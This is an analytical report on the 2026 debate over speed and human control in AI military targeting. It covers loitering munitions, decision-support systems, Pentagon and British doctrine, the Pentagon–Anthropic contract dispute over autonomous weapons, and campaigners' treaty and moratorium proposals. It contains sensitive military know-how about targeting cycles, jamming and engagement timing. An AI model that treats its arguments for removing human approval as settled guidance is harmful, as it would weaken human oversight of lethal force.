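# Speed and the human role in AI targeting: the positions of campaigners and defence officials

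## What is in dispute, and between whom

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search for targets, rank them and, in some weapons, attack them. For more than a decade, governments, human rights groups and the Red Cross have argued over how much of this work a machine may do. Campaigners say a machine must not decide whom to kill. Many defence officials answer that a force that needs a person to make each decision will be too slow, and will lose to an enemy that lets its machines decide.

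António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called for a ban on weapons that choose and kill targets by themselves, which he describes as "morally repugnant". In April 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) approved a revised doctrine on how its forces pick targets, but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters read the document. Their account, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a new chapter on the future, according to which the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Five months later, critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

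In this dispute, the word "decide" can refer to many different choices. A modern air strike involves many decisions by many people, most of them made well before anyone fires, and a machine can take over some of these decisions while people still make the rest.

### One strike from start to finish

Military manuals describe a targeting cycle, the steps from finding a possible target to attacking it and assessing the result. They divide the cycle differently. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several of these versions into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing what it achieved. In practice the phases overlap, and later ones can lead back to earlier ones.

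Commanders set goals such as stopping ammunition from reaching enemy troops across a river. Blanchard and Bruun think that serious AI support for setting such goals is still more of an aspiration than a fact, though computer wargames may influence what commanders aim for.

Next, analysts look for the ammunition, and software can do much of the searching. A program combines drone video, intercepted phone signals and months of traffic data. It flags a warehouse at the edge of a town, because lorries stop there at night in a pattern like that at known depots, and places it fourth on a list of sixty. Another program proposes a bomb and estimates how many civilians live within reach of the blast. An officer reads the list and approves the warehouse. This example is invented, but the tools are plausible. According to Blanchard and Bruun, armed forces reportedly already use AI to nominate and rank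 targets, including people whose daily movements resemble those of suspected fighters, and a US technology start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps to choose the munition.

An armed drone then flies to the town. Software tracks the lorries and alerts the drone's crew when the lorries arrive, and a crew member studies the picture and fires. The army could instead have sent a loitering munition, which doesn't need a crew member to fire. This small drone circles over an area until its sensors detect something that fits a stored description, then dives on it. The officer who launches it knows what kind of target it will hit, such as a lorry with a certain shape and heat signature, but cannot know which lorry or when.

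Afterwards, software compares pictures from before and after the attack and estimates the damage. If the ammunition still gets through, the search starts again.

The crew member in this story makes a real choice, but software had already singled out the building from thousands of others and supplied the civilian estimate. Arguments about who "decided" the strike often go wrong because one person is talking about firing the weapon and another about putting the building on the target list.

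### Advice, weapons and the place of the person

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action for a person to accept, change or reject. In the invented strike, the loitering munition is an autonomous weapon, and the program that listed the warehouse is a decision-support system.

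An autonomous weapon can be a simple device with no AI. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), counts landmines as a crude example, since a mine goes off when something in its surroundings triggers it. The same definition covers the automatic guns that shoot down missiles heading for a ship. The Pentagon's definition is close to the ICRC's and expressly includes weapons that an operator can override.

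The British Ministry of Defence used to define autonomous weapons differently. It called a system "autonomous" only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", so it could say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suspect a political purpose behind that wording, which the ministry has since softened. They also report that a UN expert group agreed in 2026 on a description much like the American one, with loss of life added. A government's promise to avoid autonomous weapons is hard to assess without knowing which definition it is using.

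Errors lead to harm differently in the two kinds of system. If the loitering munition mistakes a farmer's lorry for an army lorry, it attacks unless something stops it. If the listing program makes the same mistake, nobody is harmed until a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the safeguards must differ too. For an autonomous weapon, these are mainly limits on targets, area and duration, plus a way to switch it off. For a decision-support system, the main safeguard is users' ability to challenge its output.

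Military writers describe the person's role by its position relative to a "loop", the repeated sequence of observing, deciding and acting:

- **Human in the loop:** a person must approve each attack before it happens, like the crew member who studies the picture and fires.
- **Human on the loop:** the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A loitering munition with a video link and an abort button would fit.
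- **Human out of the loop:** after activation nobody watches or can intervene. The same munition ends up here if it has no link to its operator.

Under the American definition, a weapon with a person on the loop is an autonomous weapon, which is easy to miss when an official offers human supervision as reassurance. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, adds a person "near" the loop, who shapes the system's thresholds and options instead of deciding on individual attacks. Annett recommends that armed forces move authority between these positions as the tempo of fighting and the risk of escalation change.

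Some systems can serve as either weapons or advisory tools. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has found, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target by itself. Because the equipment is the same in both modes, Blanchard and Bruun doubt that one can permanently sort systems into weapons and advisory tools without asking how their users have configured them and under what orders.

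### Three rules of the law of war

All parties accept that the law of war, or international humanitarian law, already covers these systems. Three of its rules matter most here.

Under the principle of *distinction*, an army may attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. It may strike a lorry bringing ammunition to a warehouse, but not a similar lorry in which a family is fleeing the town.

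*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If a warehouse holds a few crates of cartridges and shares a wall with a full block of flats, an army must not attack it.

Attackers must take *precautions*, which means doing everything feasible to verify the target and limit harm to civilians, and calling off the attack if the facts are not what they believed. For example, a crew about to fire on a warehouse would call off the attack if it checked again and saw children getting off a bus at the door.

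A judgment that something is a lawful target can go out of date. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a warehouse is one only while it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage, so its entry on a target list can become wrong within days. A person's status can change even faster. The ICRC points out that a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it may look alike to a sensor, though the law protects only the first. It concludes that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge in advance every strike it might carry out, over the whole area and period in which it is active.

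The law makes some allowance for haste. Watson (2026) writes in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that commanders must apply all three rules in good faith on the information they have at the time, even under uncertainty and time pressure. Haste therefore never suspends the rules. It can reduce what they require in practice, because "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, and an officer with ten seconds can check less than one with an hour.

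The ICRC puts a limit on this reasoning by arguing that an attacker cannot choose a weapon too fast for anyone to interrupt and then plead that interruption was impossible. On its reading, the rule on precautions may require the attacker to use a slower weapon if doing so is feasible and would spare civilians. The ICRC concedes that states disagree about how much the existing rules require for autonomous weapons.

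### The parties

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of civil-society groups. According to the Turkish broadcaster A News, it wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. Human Rights Watch (2026), which joined the coalition and Amnesty International in a public appeal in November, asked states to start negotiating a treaty at that month's UN conference in Geneva. The states agreed only to two more years of expert work. The ICRC, whose mandate is to promote the law of war and prevent suffering in armed conflict, also wants a treaty. It bases its proposals mostly on rules that states have already accepted.

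Defence ministries are on the other side of the dispute from the campaigners. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard than the campaigners' "meaningful human control". The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has told Congress that the military will soon have a command for autonomous warfare, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. British officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One of them argued that adversaries will not bother to keep a person in the loop, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

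AI companies sell to defence ministries and sometimes try to set terms. Anthropic supplies its Claude models for use on the Pentagon's classified networks. The two fell out because Anthropic insisted that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

Both camps are divided internally. The ICRC observes that armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and under live supervision. It would like a treaty to hold them to roughly that practice, and does not ask states to scrap the automatic guns on their ships. Its paper does not cover decision-support systems. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, regard those systems as equally urgent and want the demand for human control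 to cover them.

A Pentagon spokesperson responded to Bloomberg's report by saying that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That is hard to reconcile with the Patriot's auto-fire mode, unless older automatic defences do not count as AI. The statement also describes the present, while the doctrine chapter that Bloomberg quoted is about the future. The same doctrine cautions against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. Semafor cites a senior US special operations officer who wants troops to be "careful" that AI delivers violence only where they intend it. Talbert (2026) also expresses unease in the defence press, in an article about AI speed replacing a commander's judgment. *The Triage Trap* opens with aircraft that have minutes of fuel left and a screen on which AI has just highlighted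 a single building.

Campaigners and defence officials disagree about less than the slogans suggest. Hardly anyone on either side wants a sailor to approve each shot at an incoming missile, and few officials say in public that a machine should choose which people die. They disagree about whether a person must judge each attack on people, vehicles or buildings in places where civilians may be present, or may set the conditions for those attacks beforehand.

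### Three ways in which speed becomes a weapon

Defence officials, critics and scholars of command all connect speed with weapons, but in different ways. Defence officials treat speed itself as a weapon, on the theory that the side which observes, decides and acts faster gains the advantage. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, associate this theory with the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. Critics such as Amoroso and colleagues argue that hurried approval turns an advisory tool into a weapon, because users with no time to check its proposals rubber-stamp them. Scholars of command warn that armies can attack each other's time to deliberate, by shaping or degrading what Annett calls the enemy's "decision-space".

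One can accept any of these claims and reject the others, but they can also all be true. They call for different evidence: the record of actual battles for the officials' theory, and studies of how people check a machine's advice for the critics' argument. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* begins from the officials' premise that a person at the "decide" step holds the whole cycle to human speed, a limit an enemy may refuse to accept. It then asks the critics' question of whether the humans supposedly in the loop are doing anything there. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) traces the difficulty to an opponent who is trying to disrupt command, since an army that takes time for oversight may find that the enemy has decided first.

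## The argument that speed is a military necessity

Officials rarely set out the case for speed in full. They give pieces of it in interviews, budget plans and answers to parliament. Put together from what ministers, officers and Pentagon officials said in 2026, it runs like this:

1. Some attacks arrive faster than a person can respond.
2. Jamming can cut the link between a weapon and its operator, and then nobody can approve an attack, however much time there is.
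3. The side that decides faster tends to win.
4. Rivals will automate their attacks whatever Western governments do.
5. Therefore armed forces must sometimes attack without a person approving each attack.

Nearly everyone already accepts the conclusion for automatic guns that shoot at incoming missiles. People disagree about which other cases it applies to, and some of the premises cover many more cases than others.

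### Ninety seconds to hit a missile

The best-known examples come from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. In *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), a March interview on the All-In podcast, he described a scenario in which the United States tries to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile from orbit as it rises towards space, using Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield. The defenders would have 90 seconds before the missile separates and releases decoys, after which they would no longer know which object carries the warhead. Michael said that a person could not react in time and might not be able to tell the objects apart by eye. He thought automatic fire carried little risk in this case because it would happen in space, against an attacking weapon.

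Michael's other example, as he told it to the online magazine Pirate Wires (2026), is a night attack on a military base. Hundreds of drones, too many for people to fight off, descend while everyone is asleep, and an AI-directed laser shoots them down. On the podcast, he asked who could oppose such a defence.

In the podcast version of the story, defenders have 90 seconds to take their easiest shot at the missile. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to cross from Asia to North America, and later shots may be possible, but the defenders would then have to pick the warhead out of a cloud of decoys. This is a weaker claim than "90 seconds to live", though it still gives a good reason to hurry.

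How much of that time a person could have depends on how long everything else takes. The numbers in this table are invented, and both columns assume an interceptor that averages 6 kilometres per second.

| Step | Nearest interceptor 330 km away | Nearest interceptor 180 km away |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the missile separates | 90 s | 90 s |
| Satellites detect and track the missile | 25 s | 25 s |
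| Computers plan the interception and send the order | 5 s | 5 s |
| Interceptor flies to the missile | 55 s | 30 s |
| Left for a decision | 5 s | 30 s |

An officer who needs twenty seconds to look at the track and approve the shot can do so if thirty are available, but with only five can press a button without checking anything. The enemy's missile sets the 90-second limit, but the defender's budget helps determine how much of that time is left for the officer's decision, because a shield with more interceptors in orbit will usually have one closer to the missile.

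Even in the right-hand column, waiting for approval reduces the chance of stopping the missile. Without the officer, the interceptor would leave at second 30 and arrive at second 60. If it missed, another could leave at once and arrive just in time. Suppose each has a 70% chance of hitting, independently of the other. The officer's twenty seconds leave time for only one try, which lowers the chance of success from 91% to 70%. The officer could restore the 91% chance by firing both interceptors together, but that would use two on every missile, which would help an enemy with many missiles.

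The sleeping base is a different case. If 300 drones approached at 150 kilometres an hour and the radar detected them 5 kilometres away, they would arrive in two minutes. One person approving each shot would have 0.4 seconds per drone, which is too short to make a decision. But the same person could take fifteen seconds to look at the radar picture and authorise the laser to fire on everything in that sector. Michael is right that nobody could approve each shot, but someone who was awake could still approve the engagement as a whole.

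At the height of the Iran war, 700 attack drones a day were taking off, according to the UK Government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*. Attackers send drones in waves to swamp the defenders. If the launches were spread evenly, there would be about one every two minutes, and a few alert crews could keep up.

In both cases, a commander can make most of the important decisions before the enemy launches anything. For the missile shield, the commander can decide which launch areas count, what speed and course mark an object as an attack, which announced space launches to exclude, and how many shots the system may fire before it stops. The commander of the base can close the airspace at night and keep the laser from pointing towards the town. Friendly aircraft need attention too. Michael mentioned that Kuwaiti forces had hit an American aircraft by mistake because they lacked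 the means to identify it. He took this as a reason for better automatic recognition, and it may be one, but it also shows that aircraft in defended airspace are not always hostile.

These are real decisions about the use of force, and the person who makes them has time to think. They also stay valid, because a course and speed that identify a missile now will still identify one an hour later.

Unlike a missile's status, a person's can change in seconds, as when a soldier surrenders. A false alarm on a crowded road kills somebody, while one in space wastes an interceptor. In missile defence, the threat itself creates the time pressure, whereas an army that means to bomb a suspected fighter's house can usually choose when to do it. Troops under fire are a harder case because the enemy determines how quickly they must act, but they at least have some idea of who is shooting at them.

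Michael draws much of this distinction himself. On All-In he said that a laser that misses a drone does little harm, that the military would take less risk in a densely populated area, and that the military was "not even close" to launching a system with real risk for civilians. His scenarios make a strong case for automatic defence against machines, but he used them to explain why the Pentagon needed a contract with no such limit.

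### Anthropic and the trouble with exceptions

Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and read its contracts. He says Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude even to plan a strike. He then negotiated with the company for three months, presenting one scenario at a time. He says Anthropic granted an exception for the hypersonic missile scenario, and then another for the drone swarm scenario.

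Michael came to think that exceptions could not work, because he couldn't predict twenty years of uses for a department of three million people and someone would have to ask for each new exception, possibly during an attack. He says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him to call if he needed another one, and that he found this irrational because nobody calls a supplier while missiles are in the air. Pirate Wires reports that Anthropic called this account "patently false" and that Michael replied that twenty people in the room could confirm it.

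The Pentagon then insisted on "all lawful use". Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to its terms, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, also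 put reliability first when he discussed the dispute on the Big Technology Podcast. He said that nobody wants dependable systems more than the soldiers who use them, and that people die when the military fields systems that work badly. He thought the dispute had more to do with personalities and politics than with policy.

The reliability objection is weak in Michael's own scenarios. If no person can stop the missile, a system that stops it six times in ten is much better than nothing, as long as its false alarms hurt nobody. The objection is strong when the targets are people, because each false alarm kills someone and waiting is often possible. The two men were therefore largely arguing about different cases. In their published accounts, neither explains why a missile shield would need a general-purpose model like Claude, when purpose-built software has fired ships' defensive guns for decades.

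Michael's argument about the telephone rules out asking permission case by case, but not a standing rule. A contract could allow automatic defence against missiles, drones and other uncrewed weapons at any hour, without a call to anyone. He would still have a reason to refuse, because somebody must interpret the rule in unclear cases, and he did not want the supplier to do it. He says Anthropic could change its model remotely, and he feared that it might shut the software off during an operation. He thinks Congress should set any further limits, and the Pentagon has its own policies, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The worry about depending on one supplier is serious, but it concerns who has authority over the software and would be just as serious if every war moved slowly.

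### When jamming cuts the link

Jamming cuts the link between operator and weapon, which is a different problem from a shortage of time. When a soldier steers a small drone by radio towards a tank, a jammer near the tank can drown out the signal and blank the soldier's screen. If the drone must then abandon the attack, a cheap transmitter can protect a tank from any number of drones. This is a strong practical argument for letting the drone finish the attack without the soldier, and it doesn't depend on assumptions about the speed of war.

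Manufacturers have responded by giving drones more autonomy. According to Semafor, AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when jamming prevents human control. Michael described a Russian and Ukrainian practice called a "kill box", in which a drone that has lost its link searches a set area for the person its operators are after. Britain makes a similar argument. According to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, defence minister Luke Pollard told parliament that autonomous weapons help forces operate in contested areas.

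But a drone that loses its link can carry on towards the tank that the soldier had already picked, in which case a person has selected the target and the machine only steers. It can also turn back or come down in a field. Both armies in Ukraine also fly some drones on fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming can't affect, though the cable adds weight and reduces range. Jamming is a reason to let a drone finish an attack alone, but letting it choose the target as well needs a further argument.

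Officers who want drones to search for targets themselves can point out that tanks move. If the chosen tank has driven behind a barn, a drone restricted to it fails, while a drone free to search may find the next tank in the column. That gain is real, but whether it justifies the risk depends on the search area. The risk is harder to justify in a village than on a stretch of mined steppe where only soldiers are present. According to *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026), a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented deaths of this kind in the war.

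Jamming can also confuse the machine. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones heading for a Russian oil facility struck one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports a theory that the Latvian military discussed: jamming may have confused the drones, which then locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. Nobody has shown that this happened. If it did, the drones had to select a target by themselves when jamming had made them less able to do so correctly.

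### Boyd's loop

The claim that the faster side wins goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described fighting as a loop of four steps. A commander *observes*, taking in reports and sensor data, then *orients*, using training, experience and expectation to work out what they mean, and then *decides* and *acts*. The action changes the situation, and the loop begins again. The enemy goes through its own loop. If one side completes its loop faster, the other keeps responding to a situation that has already passed, and each late response leaves it more confused.

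The argument is strongest when a modest gain in speed turns certain failure into success, as in a hypothetical artillery duel. One side's guns fire and move on every six minutes. An enemy that needs ten minutes to shell them after spotting them will always hit an empty field. If it cuts that time to four minutes, it destroys the guns.

The UK Government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) gives £1.8 billion over four years to a "Digital Targeting Web", a network meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons so that British forces can strike faster than their adversaries. A related army system called Asgard uses AI to find and rank targets and suggest weapons for them. *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, by the campaign group Drone Wars, quotes General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army, as saying that the digital part of the targeting chain used to take hours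 or days and now takes seconds or minutes.

Walker's figures complicate the case for removing the person, because Asgard had a human in the loop when he gave them. If the figures are right, the army cut the process from hours to minutes while keeping the officer's approval. Most of the delay must then have come from other steps, presumably passing information between units and matching targets to weapons.

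The same is true of the artillery duel. Suppose the officer's check takes thirty seconds of the four minutes. Without the check, the shells land after three and a half minutes, but the enemy's guns are there either way. Being faster matters a great deal when it lets an army strike before its target moves, and much less beyond that. A defender of speed can reply that the enemy will adapt. If it starts moving its guns every three minutes and 45 seconds, the shells will hit them only without the check. That is fair, but it means the value of removing the check has to be measured for each kind of target, rather than inferred from the general truth that speed is good.

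Orientation, the second step in Boyd's loop, poses a greater problem for the argument for speed. Annett, who believes that tempo brings advantage, writes that machines increasingly do this step. If the software has misread the scene, a faster loop means acting on the mistake sooner. And if commanders only choose between options that software has already framed, they have lost influence over the orientation on which their decision depends.

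Some senior officers worry about what happens when both sides speed up. Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria, who commands Pakistan's Army Rocket Force, told the annual Shangri-La Dialogue defence summit in Singapore in May that AI compresses Boyd's loop until "a human can't evaluate the situation fast enough". He expected people in that position to act irrationally and go to extremes, according to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*. Zakria agrees with advocates of automation that people can't keep up, but he treats this as a danger in itself.

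General Onno Eichelsheim, the Dutch chief of defence, agreed at the same meeting that AI brings a huge risk of escalation, but said that he was not naive and that armed forces would use AI and were already doing so. Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, said that AI might one day help to protect civilians, but that only its negative side was visible so far.

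Annett's scheme for shifting authority between people and machines would keep a person in the loop when a decision commits a country or might escalate a war. That is sensible as long as commanders can tell when they are facing such a decision. In a border crisis, shooting down a drone may be routine air defence or the first shot of a war, and the software will not be able to distinguish between them.

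### Rivals, and the British reconsideration

Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister, argued that adversaries will not bother to keep a person in the loop. He told the Financial Times after a drone industry meeting in Riga that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to take the human out "when required". Taken literally, these two statements contradict each other. Carns seems to have meant that a person should normally approve attacks, with automatic attack held in reserve.

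He insisted that this was existing policy, and the wording of the 2022 policy gives him some support. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but does not require a person to approve each attack. Carns noted that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. Britain's 2024 assurance to the UN that it has no fully autonomous weapons does not rule out such attacks either, because it covers only weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility.

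According to the Financial Times, some officials want to go further and make human involvement optional. The government also began a review in February of its rules on uncrewed and autonomous systems, to bring them up to date with "the current era of threat". Ministers have so far continued to insist on human involvement. Pollard said in a written answer that month, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026), that AI can speed up targeting but that the government cannot delegate responsibility for the use of force to machines. He repeated the demand for human involvement in December. Jessica Dorsey, a lawyer at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment bans removing people from targeting decisions, but she expected that doing so would strain the law on responsibility, foreseeable harm and the protection of civilians.

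Carns cited what rivals will do, a reason British officials often give. In an exchange recorded by Westminster Brief, a member of parliament quoted to ministers the government's Strategic Defence Review, which states that Britain's competitors are "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards". A senior military official said in a London lecture that machines were already hunting people in Ukraine. The evidence about particular rivals is patchier than these remarks suggest. Russia is thought to use Lancet drones that strike by themselves, but the extent of human involvement is unclear, the Financial Times reports. China has called for international rules on military AI, but its position paper does not mention restrictions on autonomous weapons, The Next Web reports, and its army is investing heavily.

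Even if the worst is true of both, it doesn't follow that Britain should copy them. A rival that attacks without checking may waste its munitions on decoys or hit its own troops, and an army still has a duty to spare civilians when its enemy ignores that duty. The most obvious need against an automated enemy is fast defence against its machines, as in the earlier example of the missile and the sleeping base, where few people object.

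A general might answer that shooting down drones is not enough to win a war. Somebody eventually has to attack the launchers and the crews, and if the enemy's machines make that ground deadly, slow attackers will die there. This is a good answer, but it works only if attacks without human approval succeed more often than attacks with it, which is Boyd's claim again. The behaviour of rivals makes it more urgent to know whether that claim is true, but doesn't help to settle it. Whether both sides might agree to hold back is a separate question.

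Carns's idea of a reserve power is probably the most defensible form of the conclusion. The case for it is that no commander can list every emergency beforehand, so the equipment should be able to attack without approval even if it normally doesn't. Asgard is already close to this. Drone Wars cites a newspaper report that the system is technically capable of running without human oversight, and officials have suggested that the human role could change. However, how narrow a reserve power is depends on the rule for using it. Carns said "when required", without saying who would decide or whether the reason could be an attack on a base, a jammed radio or simply a long list of targets.

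### Hegseth's memo and another kind of speed

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon. A passage headed "Speed Wins" is mostly about how fast the department adopts and improves its software, rather than how fast it carries out strikes. Hegseth argues that military AI will be a race, so the department must "weaponize learning speed" and manage "cycle time and adoption rates".

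The orders around this passage are largely about administration. The newest commercial models must reach the forces within 30 days of release. Offices that refuse to share data must justify the refusal within seven days. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in statute, and AI contracts must allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, the demand that Anthropic resisted. The memo has no rule about how long an officer may spend on a target. Michael was talking about the same kind of speed when he said that "speed defines victory in the AI era" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He then promised that the department would match the AI industry's pace.

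The memo touches on the speed of attack. Hegseth orders seven showcase projects, and one of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is another name for the targeting cycle. He also wants monthly reports on the "operational cycle-time" of all seven projects, but doesn't define the term. Since the seven include office software, it may mean only the time a team needs to revise its product. But if the managers of a targeting project must report a shorter cycle each month, they will see the minutes an officer spends checking as an obvious place to save time.

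Fast adoption and fast attack do not require each other. An army could update its software every month and still have an officer approve each strike, and navies have run automatic guns for decades on equipment that hardly changed. Hegseth hints at an indirect connection when he calls for updates faster than the enemy can adapt. Enemies change their decoys and jamming, so recognition software that was accurate in spring may be poor by autumn. Frequent updates could keep it accurate, and accurate software is safer to use with less supervision.

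They could also make it harder to know how a weapon will behave. A commander who sets the conditions for an automatic weapon beforehand relies on tests of its behaviour. Suppose the commander wants 95% confidence that the weapon picks a wrong target less than once in a thousand attacks. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, this takes about 3,000 trials without an error, or 60 days at 50 trials a day. If a new model arrives after 30 days, testers have finished 1,500 trials, enough to rule out an error rate above about one in 500, and must start again on a system that may behave differently. Simulation could provide far more trials, and another of the seven projects is meant to speed it up, but a simulation tests the weapon only against surprises that somebody thought to include.

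Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". He also writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It isn't clear what he means by alignment. He could mean agreement among the department's many offices, which would make the sentence an ordinary complaint about bureaucracy. In AI research, the word means that a system does what its makers and users intend. If he means this, he is accepting a greater risk that systems won't do what they are intended to do, and advance approval depends on keeping that risk small.

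The British plan covers both kinds of speed. It describes a network for faster strikes and claims that whoever gets new technology to the troops "most quickly will win". It also promises policies on dependable and responsible AI, which are still to come. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing, and warn that rapid investment without testing may undermine the security that the investment is supposed to bring. Annett, a researcher at the Pentagon's National Defense University, recommends that the Pentagon measure the quality of its decisions. Hegseth's memo orders measurements of deployment speed, cycle time, use and "mission impact", but does not mention wrong targets.

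## The case against linking AI to weapons

Defence officials emphasise what an army loses by waiting, but their critics start with the people it might attack and ask who has judged that it may attack them. The critics agree that autonomous weapons need a treaty, but only some also want armies to stop using AI to choose targets. A reason that supports a treaty may not support that further demand.

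### The treaty

Despite its name, the coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban only autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can properly control, a call it repeated at the UN in New York in May 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch also want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. According to Human Rights Watch, the three organisations jointly appealed in November 2026 for a one-year mandate to negotiate the treaty as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

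The ICRC has a more detailed proposal. It would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon outright: those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people directly. It would allow the rest within strict limits:

- They may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.
- They may operate only for a limited time, in a limited area and for a limited number of attacks.
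- They may operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise them and switch them off in time. Otherwise they must destroy or disable themselves.

A ship's automatic gun could meet these rules, but a loitering munition that searches for supply lorries outside a town would not, because a lorry is military only through its use and people live nearby. The rule about civilians would probably restrict armies most. It would bar autonomous weapons from attacking even a plainly military target, such as a tank, in an inhabited village.

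In August 2026 the heads of the UN and the ICRC, Guterres and Spoljaric, renewed a joint call for binding rules. They warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line" by letting machines target people on their own. But they did not ask for a blanket ban, PBS noted.

### From weapons to advice

Stop Killer Robots originally dealt only with autonomous weapons. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it has widened its mandate to AI targeting and decision-support systems, though a treaty on autonomous weapons remains its main aim. It explains the change by describing a "pipeline of harm", which starts when somebody collects personal data without consent and ends with a weapon. For example, a program might list a man as a suspected fighter because of the people he phones. If an officer accepts the listing and sends a crewed aircraft, the treaty would not protect the man.

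In June 2026 the UN held three days of talks on military AI, which the United States did not attend, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). For those talks, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called for an immediate moratorium on the use of any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". States could lift it once they met certain conditions. The data must be reliable and collected without violating human rights. The pace and number of decisions must stay within what users can mentally handle. Life-and-death decisions must not become automatic in practice, and the systems must be predictable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch also argues that an army can't use a shortage of time it created itself as an excuse for skipping checks.

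The moratorium's scope depends on the word "basis", which the organisation does not define. If software flags a warehouse and analysts then confirm from their own sources that it holds ammunition, it is unclear whether AI was the basis for the attack. Read narrowly, the moratorium bars attacks based solely on a program's output. A broad reading covers every target that a program first suggested, and would force some armies to rebuild much of their targeting.

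Other groups go further. In Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, 137 organisations ask states to halt the use of AI tools in targeting. CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* dates the statement to 15 June 2026. Amnesty and Stop Killer Robots signed it, but Human Rights Watch is not on the list. The signatories want companies to stop selling decision-support systems for targeting, and to withhold them even for non-lethal military decisions until accountability and meaningful human control are possible. They doubt that a supplier can rely on contract terms, as Anthropic tried to do, because companies may have little say over their products after signing a contract. They also reject the "human in the loop" as a remedy "at present", arguing that hurried review turns into rubber-stamping.

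The peace organisation PAX and the campaign group Privacy International also want a moratorium. In PAX's *When algorithms go to war*, the two groups call on investors to require the companies they finance to guarantee that their work does not contribute to AI systems for the use of force.

Oddly, the treaty would allow an autonomous weapon to attack a tank in an empty field, while a broadly worded moratorium would bar a program from pointing out the same tank to an officer. Campaigners could reply that the moratorium is temporary, and that many of the targets on AI-generated lists are people and buildings. The second point explains why they worry about the software, but it is also a reason to word the moratorium more narrowly.

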